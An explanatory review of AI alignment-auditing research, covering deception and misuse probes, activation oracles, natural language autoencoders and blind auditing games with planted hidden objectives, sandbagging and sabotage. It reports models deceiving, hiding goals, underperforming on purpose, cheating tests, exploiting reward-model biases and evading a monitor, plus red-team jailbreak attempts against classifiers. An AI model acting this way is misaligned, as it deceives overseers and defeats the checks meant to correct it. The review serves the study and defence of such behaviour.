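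A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. They did not see the same effect when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. A probe that did not classify the reply "I am Qwen" as deceptive in the first case might therefore be right, even though the reply is false.

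Even when a model misleads someone, it may be acting out of habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that earned rewards for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to evade the monitor, or training may have given it a harsher tone for some nationalities.

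Researchers can label a response as deceptive more clearly when the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. But if they count only these responses as deceptive, they will label all unstated deception as honest. They then can't tell whether a probe detects deception or only text about deception.

### A larger and more varied training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid some of these difficulties by looking for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its motive. They collected 163,016 transcripts, and the text of most of them shows whether the model's last statement is false. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a true or false reply. Their strongest probes are also much more complex than the Apollo probe. One is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the last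 exchange.

One study tested probes on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done anything wrong and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of tasks, while the best language models that read the agents' actions, but not their reasoning, had AUCs of 0.977 and 0.976. The probes scored only slightly higher, but they cost far less to run. The comparison left out some of the strongest language models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, because those models refused too many of the requests.

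A test on hidden goals produced a more impressive result. Two model organisms deny having the same goal, but only one is lying. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, so a reader cannot tell which denials are false. The transformer probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold set on its training data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that their probes also work well in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective. Poor results from simple probes therefore do not show that activations lack the information needed to detect deception.

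These lies still did not arise naturally, because the researchers told the agents to pursue the side tasks and trained the models to have hidden goals. Only 5.5% of the training transcripts include reasoning, although most frontier models now reason before they answer.

The results also depended on what the researchers asked. For one set of tasks, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested. The other set had longer runs, where general questions caused false alarms, so they asked about actions "towards a hidden side task". An auditor might not know enough about the misconduct to choose the right question. These probes also look for false statements, so they aren't meant to catch an agent that misleads someone with carefully chosen true ones.

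### Misuse probes for Gemini and Claude

Developers already use probes to detect misuse. Labels are less of a problem here than for deception, because an expert can usually read a request and judge whether it is dangerous. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes developed to screen prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has since used the paper's findings to deploy misuse probes in its Gemini products.

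Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts, and the simplest ones failed on very long prompts. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, all the remaining tokens in the prompt score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average score above zero. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is 1.2, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe misses it.

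Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the request but also gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues' compromise was to average over windows of ten tokens and take the highest window. They compared several probes with Gemini itself acting as a classifier:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
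|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much. The window method still has a serious weakness against the attacks rewritten as stories. Miss rates also depend on the threshold, which the researchers set by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

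*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

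The probe has to judge a reply while Claude is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat that opening as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each token's error a weight:

weight of token t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

z_t is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens. If the opening scores −3 and the harmful part scores 4, a token in the harmful part gets about 1,100 times as much weight as one in the opening. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

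On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which suggests that it partly detects the topic. These false positives matter less in a system where a second classifier checks what the probe flags.

The 0.05% figure does not show how many of the flagged exchanges were harmless, or how many harmful ones got through. The evidence on missed attacks comes from people hired to break the system, who found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight test questions in an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. This is strong evidence that the whole system resists one category of misuse, but does not show how well the probe would do alone or against other threats.

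### Other languages and other models

A misuse probe trained in English may not work as well in other languages. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on two small open models to detect harmful prompts, using only English text, and tested them in other languages. The probes performed worse in languages with less available text when the harmless test prompts closely resembled harmful ones. Easier harmless prompts hid this drop. An auditor should therefore ask how closely the harmless test prompts resembled the harmful ones before relying on a good multilingual score.

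Auditors also need to train a new probe for each model, since the same position in two models' activations may not mean the same thing. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found almost no similarity between the directions of probes for harmful replies in four model families. A probe may transfer poorly even between two versions of one model. Probes trained on the chat versions of Mistral and Llama had AUCs of only 0.717 and 0.700 on the versions from before chat training. But *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* found that retraining a probe after fine-tuning made no meaningful difference. Because results vary, an auditor should test the probe again after each update.

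An auditor without access to a model's activations can run the model's transcripts through an open model and probe the open model instead. *AgentDecept* got the AUC of 0.979 by replaying Gemini's agent transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash. As with Jiang and colleagues' reader model, this method cannot reveal anything that Gemini left out of the transcript.

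## Tools that describe activations in plain language

A researcher trains a probe to answer one question chosen in advance. Newer tools use a second language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle answers the auditor's questions about an activation, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activation without needing a question. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes NLAs as common in audits before a model's release, though its examples all come from Anthropic.

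### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the target model to accept activations as part of its prompt. The auditor writes a question, such as "Is this statement true?", after a few placeholder tokens. At an early layer, the software takes an activation v from the target model, rescales it, and adds it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder:

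h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Training the oracle requires questions with known answers, and the researchers used about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions the target model had received, others asked yes-or-no questions about labelled texts, and the rest asked the oracle to predict the tokens just before or after the activations. The last kind needs no human labels because the answers are already in the text.

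The oracles were tested on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret.

Oracles often guess wrong, and they were not trained to express uncertainty, so a guess looks the same as a well-founded answer. The question can also suggest the answer. If an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, "yes" is a plausible guess whatever the activation contains.

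In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewording of a question could shift scores by about 10% in either direction. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. These oracles learned question answering from a single narrow dataset, so better training might reduce both problems.

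### Training a natural language autoencoder

The same researchers at Anthropic developed the NLA partly to avoid the need for known answers. It consists of two models, both made from copies of the target model. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor R turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z = V(h)

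The researchers first rescale every activation to length one. The verbalizer never receives the text that produced the activation, and the reconstructor receives only the description.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the last token. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. At this stage, an NLA's reconstructions typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

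Training then switched from the summaries to reinforcement learning. The verbalizer received a higher reward when its description led to a smaller reconstruction error, while the reconstructor kept learning to rebuild activations from the latest descriptions. The variance explained rose to between 60% and 80%, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding about the same amount. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 38% to 71% took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

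### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The loss does not require descriptions to be true. In the triangle of French, code and law, French had the direction (1, 0) and code had (−0.5, 0.87). A verbalizer could write "code" for every French text and "French" for every text containing code, if the reconstructor turned the word "code" into (1, 0) and the word "French" into (−0.5, 0.87). The loss would then be zero even though these descriptions were false.

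The initial summaries make this kind of private code less likely, as does a penalty that discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far during reinforcement learning. Some early runs without the summaries ended in garbled text even as the variance explained went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished NLAs for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

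Descriptions can still be false. Suppose a text is about a Korean dynasty and the description names a king whom the text never mentions. The name still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so the error may not harm the reconstruction and could even improve it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether the description is correct.

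*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this difference on one released NLA. The NLA's reconstructor turned competing descriptions into activations, and the description whose activation was closer to the original won. The NLA's own description beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It won only 60.2% of the time against copies of itself with one claim changed to something false.

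That figure comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it is compatible with guessing. The test also assumes that the NLA's own description is true. Where the original claim was false, the judge had no good reason to prefer either version, which would pull the result towards 50%. However, the judge could compare each description with the real activation, which a human auditor can't do.

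### Confabulated details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call false claims of this kind "confabulations". They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims from each description and check them against the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training.

Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. False claims were usually related to the text. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a real source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. When the last ten tokens of each text were read separately, claims that recurred across tokens were more likely to be true.

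They therefore read descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur. This is sensible, but descriptions of neighbouring tokens aren't independent evidence. The same verbalizer generates all of them from similar activations, so it can repeat the same mistake.

The reconstructor offers another possible check, because deleting a false claim should worsen the reconstruction less than deleting a true one. This was true on average, but the results for individual claims were too noisy to rely on.

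All of this concerns claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. An auditor is more interested in claims about the model's reasoning, such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader", and nobody has measured how often those are false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that these claims could be false too and advises corroborating a finding by other methods before fully trusting it.

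### Editing a description to steer the model

One way to corroborate a claim about reasoning is to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned to end with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the second line.

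The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers steered the model along the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

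This is evidence that the description captured something the model used. It is weaker evidence that the model had a plan, because pushing the activations towards "mouse" could make the word more likely for other reasons.

A second experiment avoids this objection because the edit to the NLA's description contained no odd numbers for the steering to promote. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

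### Checking readings of evaluation awareness

Steering is less useful for checking whether a model privately suspects it is being tested, because no particular output would confirm the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion and checked whether the NLA's readings changed in the same direction.

For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a grader look for signs of test recognition in the NLA's descriptions. A single positive description was enough to flag the transcript. They then made three comparisons:

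- Test transcripts and real use. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. In coding sessions by Anthropic's own staff, 2 of 50 transcripts were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations.
- Steering towards and away from test recognition. Readings rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations that the researchers steered in both directions.
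- Prompts rewritten to look more realistic. Readings fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Another explanation is that the verbalizer itself may recognise the test. It is a copy of the target model, so if an activation encodes "engineer", "affair" and "shutdown", the verbalizer could infer that this is a well-known blackmail test and include that in its description, even if the target model had not inferred it. The first and third comparisons cannot rule this out, because they change the text as well as the target model's suspicions. The steering comparison is better evidence because it changes the activations directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that the verbalizer's ability to make such inferences is limited, because it receives only one activation at a time.

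Even if the readings do track suspicion, the share of transcripts flagged is a poor measure of how common it is. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 descriptions would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, the model openly mentioned being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged. The researchers recommend using the readings to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

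### Tests with known answers

The first NLA study included five tests with known answers, such as identifying a user's occupation, and scores improved during training. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model that only read the text would probably have done well on all of them. The tests could therefore be used to compare NLAs with each other, but not to establish that an auditor needed one.

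Bazzani and Mossing have since built harder tests, using NLAs for the small open model Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model had to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, it guessed more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text. The activations evidently contained information that the model could not report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an auditor with a strong model to read transcripts would gain less from an NLA.

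In another test, which is closer to an investigation, Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge read the NLA's description and decided whether the mark had misled the model or it would have made the same mistake without the mark. Performance stopped improving after 100 of 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, and none of the changes Bazzani and Mossing made to the NLA helped.

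With more training, the NLA's reconstructions kept improving, but its descriptions became less likely to include a plausible method behind Qwen's answers to maths problems and worse at revealing a book's period. An auditor therefore shouldn't choose between two NLAs by variance explained alone.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce confabulation by rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. Adding the reward only for a final 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere.

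The most discouraging result comes from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?* They looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model misdescribed it in only 1 of 30 attempts.

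Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which edits would change a behaviour. It saw the transcript and, in some runs, could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no difference. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. NLA descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

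Supporters of NLAs often argue that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which auditors then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's output suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data.

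This criticism is more credible because Ong and Kantamneni, two of the NLA's lead developers, co-wrote the study. The study covers behaviour whose cause is visible in the prompt, which gives a good reader of transcripts a large advantage, so it does not show that NLAs are useless for audits. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools are most needed when no such edit could settle the question, as with unstated evaluation awareness, but they regard the failure as a bad sign for those cases too.

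### Coverage and error compared with sparse autoencoders

An auditor can't tell whether an NLA that explains 60% to 80% of the variance covers more than the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, which explained at least 65%. The figures come from different models and layers, and an NLA's score ignores the length of each activation. A score of 70% also doesn't mean that the NLA has described 70% of an activation correctly, because false details can help with reconstruction.

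An NLA can describe an activation in any words in the model's vocabulary, while an SAE can only represent it with the features in its dictionary. This helps explain why audit agents with an NLA sometimes identified a planted motive that SAEs trained on similar text did not reveal. An oracle can also use any words, but the auditor has to think of what to ask it.

The results of all three tools depend on which layers they read. Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B was better at naming a concept inserted at layer 12 when given activations from layer 12 or 18. An NLA that read 28 layers at once also did better on this test. NLAs can be applied to the difference between two models' activations as well. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those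 of a version trained to hide a secret word. The NLA recovered the word for most of the versions they tested.

Cost limits an NLA's coverage far more than an SAE's. The NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and agents' transcripts are often longer. Averaging activations over many tokens saves money but can hide a signal that appears at only one position. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging made secret words harder to recover but made invented facts easier to detect, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invention.

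An SAE latent always gives the same number for the same activation, but an NLA may describe the same activation differently each time. An auditor also cannot trace a claim in an NLA's description to the part of the activation that produced it.

A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. Other interpretability methods might detect the trigger even if the model could not describe it.

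## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

Predicting which edit will change a known behaviour is only part of an auditor's job. The auditor first has to notice that something is wrong, then work out what it is and decide whether the evidence is good enough to report. In a real audit, there is no list of the model's actual faults to check the findings against. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, describe two main problems with audits like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4 before its release: the audits take a lot of researchers' time, and it is hard to tell whether they have missed anything.

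A blind audit solves the second problem by testing auditors on a model whose hidden behaviour is already known to the people who planted it. A red team trains this model, called a model organism. A blue team investigates it without being told what the behaviour is, and a grader compares the blue team's conclusions with the truth. If the red team also includes some models without a planted behaviour, the audit can measure false alarms as well as misses.

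### A hidden objective and four teams

The best-known example is the game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Its target was the model that recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide the reason.

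*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams discovered the hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites the game as evidence for giving auditors internal access, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. But this comparison doesn't show how much the tools contributed, since access to the data could explain the difference.

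Later work suggests that the data mattered a great deal. Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. The successful SAE may therefore have been a complicated way of searching the training data. An auditor who has that data could search it directly, and one who doesn't may be unable to train such an SAE.

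### Agents with a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar audit to see whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could work without the training data. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text that included none of the invented documents. However, the NLA started as a copy of the target, so it could draw on what the target had learned from those documents.

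The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original game. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use the NLA, use the SAE or search the training data. An audit succeeded only if the report established that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that, without the training data, agents with the NLA succeeded in 12% of runs, while those with only conversation or SAE tools almost never did. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits.

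A success rate of 12% is useful if an auditor can recognise the right answer. Eighteen independent runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.88¹⁸), but most of the reports would be wrong. The auditor would need another way to identify a correct one, such as testing the target for behaviour that only one explanation predicts.

The researchers also knew which layer to read. They placed the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but not the idea behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose and might have to train several NLAs.

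Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, unexpectedly did better than agents that could search all the training data. Those with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. Those with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from later training and looked there. The NLA raised the success rate when agents had all the data, but not when they had only the pretraining text. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the audit.

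### AuditBench's 56 models

All these results come from one target model. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out which tools work across many models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two of the four learned the behaviour from documents that describe it, and the other two from conversations that demonstrate it. One model in each pair received stronger training against confessing the behaviour than the other.

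The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
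|---|---|
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the agent chooses the opening words of the target's reply. In the batched versions, a second model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results.

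The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, steering towards honesty, steering towards confession, and the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer directly into predicted words. They helped mainly on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the success rate was 40.2% with chat alone and averaged 46.9% with a white-box tool. Steering towards honesty pulled that average down by scoring 11 points below chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, while SAEs and the logit lens made little difference on any kind of target.

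SAEs did help in some cases. One planted behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when the conversation turns to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found it in one of 16 runs on one version of the model. With an SAE, the agent found it in eight, after seeing latents for AI governance and criticism of government and asking about AI policy. The count was 14 with activation oracles and 15 with two of the batched black-box tools.

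### Why the black-box tools did best

Text completion, user sampling and prefilling did no better than chat alone when offered without batches. The improvement therefore seems to have come from trying many different prompts, which the agent rarely did by itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without batches, the agent never used it.

Varied prompts are especially useful for finding behaviours that appear only in a particular setting. One planted behaviour is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. With batched user sampling, the target wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the target treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

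By contrast, the SAE, activation oracle and logit lens each returned readings only from the same 50 general prompts, which the agent could not choose, and at a single layer. A latent for praising Anthropic's staff is unlikely to become active when nobody in the conversation works there. AuditBench therefore compares a broad search of the target's outputs with a narrow search of its activations, and an SAE that the agent could run on any conversation might have done better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents could run the NLA on conversations they chose, and most of their successes came from doing so.

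Good evidence did not always lead the agent to a correct guess. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. The SAE produced a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure a "tool-to-agent gap".

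A tool can also distract the auditing agent. Steering towards honesty often made targets admit to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target roughly one-third as often as it did with chat alone. Some of these problems may shrink with agents stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is now well behind the best models. But a human auditor could also waste limited time on false leads.

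### How the target's training changed the results

The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the planted behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training. There, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

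The success of batched text completion depended most on the training method. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned from documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the other two groups. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour can apparently be led to write similar ones, but a model that picked up a bad habit from its rewards would have no such documents to reproduce.

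The same concern applies to the NLA result. The target model's training documents included an explanation of its hidden motive and the name of the supposed study, and some of the NLA's descriptions also included that name. An NLA might be much worse at describing a motive that no training document had stated.

Models with planted behaviours can also have accidental faults. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their original targets sometimes ran past the end of a reply and made up the user's next message. A mistake in the data for the stronger training against confession had caused this. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an agent that reported this fault would have scored nothing for it, even though the problem was real.

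### Two games with clean models

Every target in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would falsely report one in a clean model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agents did not audit a clean model either. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included clean models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* to test whether auditors could avoid false alarms. They say the earlier game by Marks and colleagues did not test this.

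Sandbagging means hiding a capability during a test. At the UK's AI Security Institute, a red team supplied two models that sandbagged on some tests and three that did not. Some of the models, including benign ones, also had harmless oddities that could mislead an auditor. The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use linear probes. It then had 80 more, in which it could also train the models. These were its stated probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

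| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Even its correct answer on Oak was partly luck. The team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a set of reasoning problems, where Oak was not sandbagging, and less suspicious of its results on the hacking exercises, where Oak was sandbagging.

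Deception probes gave better evidence than transcripts but did not change the outcome. They correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tasks, but the harmless oddities also triggered them. The blue team would have done somewhat better by following the probes, but it had no good way to check them and gave them little weight. After the answers were revealed, Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs and probes trained specifically on sandbagging. Both showed some promise, but there was no strong evidence that either would have let the blue team win.

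The most useful method was to train a model briefly on the test it might be failing on purpose. Training on a single correct example restored both sandbaggers to full performance. Some benign models improved too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know how capable a model is. However, models trained directly to underperform may recover more easily than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

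*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result on an easier problem. Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to evade an audit. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts for each of these models and for two benign ones. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge all five without knowing which was which.

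Bowman identified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts had almost always noted the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of summaries. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

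This audit relied on behaviour, so it does not support any claim about interpretability tools. It is good evidence that a person who reads the right transcripts can catch a model that does not try to hide. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtle underperformance would be much harder to detect, because each bad answer could look like an honest mistake. Their benign models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to identify.

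### What carries over to a frontier model

In most of these audits, the auditor knew or could assume that the model had a planted behaviour. AuditBench also allowed ten guesses, so a successful run could include nine wrong ones. Some of its planted behaviours, such as flattery, are ones an agent might guess about any chatbot. Running the same agent on unmodified Llama 3.3 would show how often it reports flattery when none was planted.

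False alarms matter more when hidden behaviours are rare. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 have a hidden objective, and an audit flags 90% of those but also 20% of clean models. It will correctly flag 18 models and wrongly flag 196, so only about 8% of the flagged models will have a hidden objective. In the games with clean models, two or three of the five targets had a planted behaviour, so a flag was much more likely to be correct.

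The games with clean models are also too small to give a useful error rate. Bowman flagged neither of the two clean models, but an auditor who wrongly flags 75% of clean models would still clear both about 6% of the time. Taylor and colleagues state that ten targets, including those in a practice game, and one blue team cannot support statistical guarantees.

It isn't clear whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small part of a model in ways that interpretability tools can often detect, which would make their targets too easy to audit. But Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform can do so without planning it in its chain of thought. A model that decided to underperform might have to reason about it there, and an auditor could read that reasoning.

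Future models may also be better at avoiding detection. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, gives this as one reason to doubt current assessments. Its author is unsure whether these assessments would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from now.

Supporters of blind audits can fairly reply that no other kind of audit comes with known answers. There are partial exceptions, such as Claude's unexpected replies in Russian. Nobody had planted that behaviour, but the faulty training data behind it confirmed a lead from an NLA. However, such cases record only what auditors found, while a blind audit also records what they missed.

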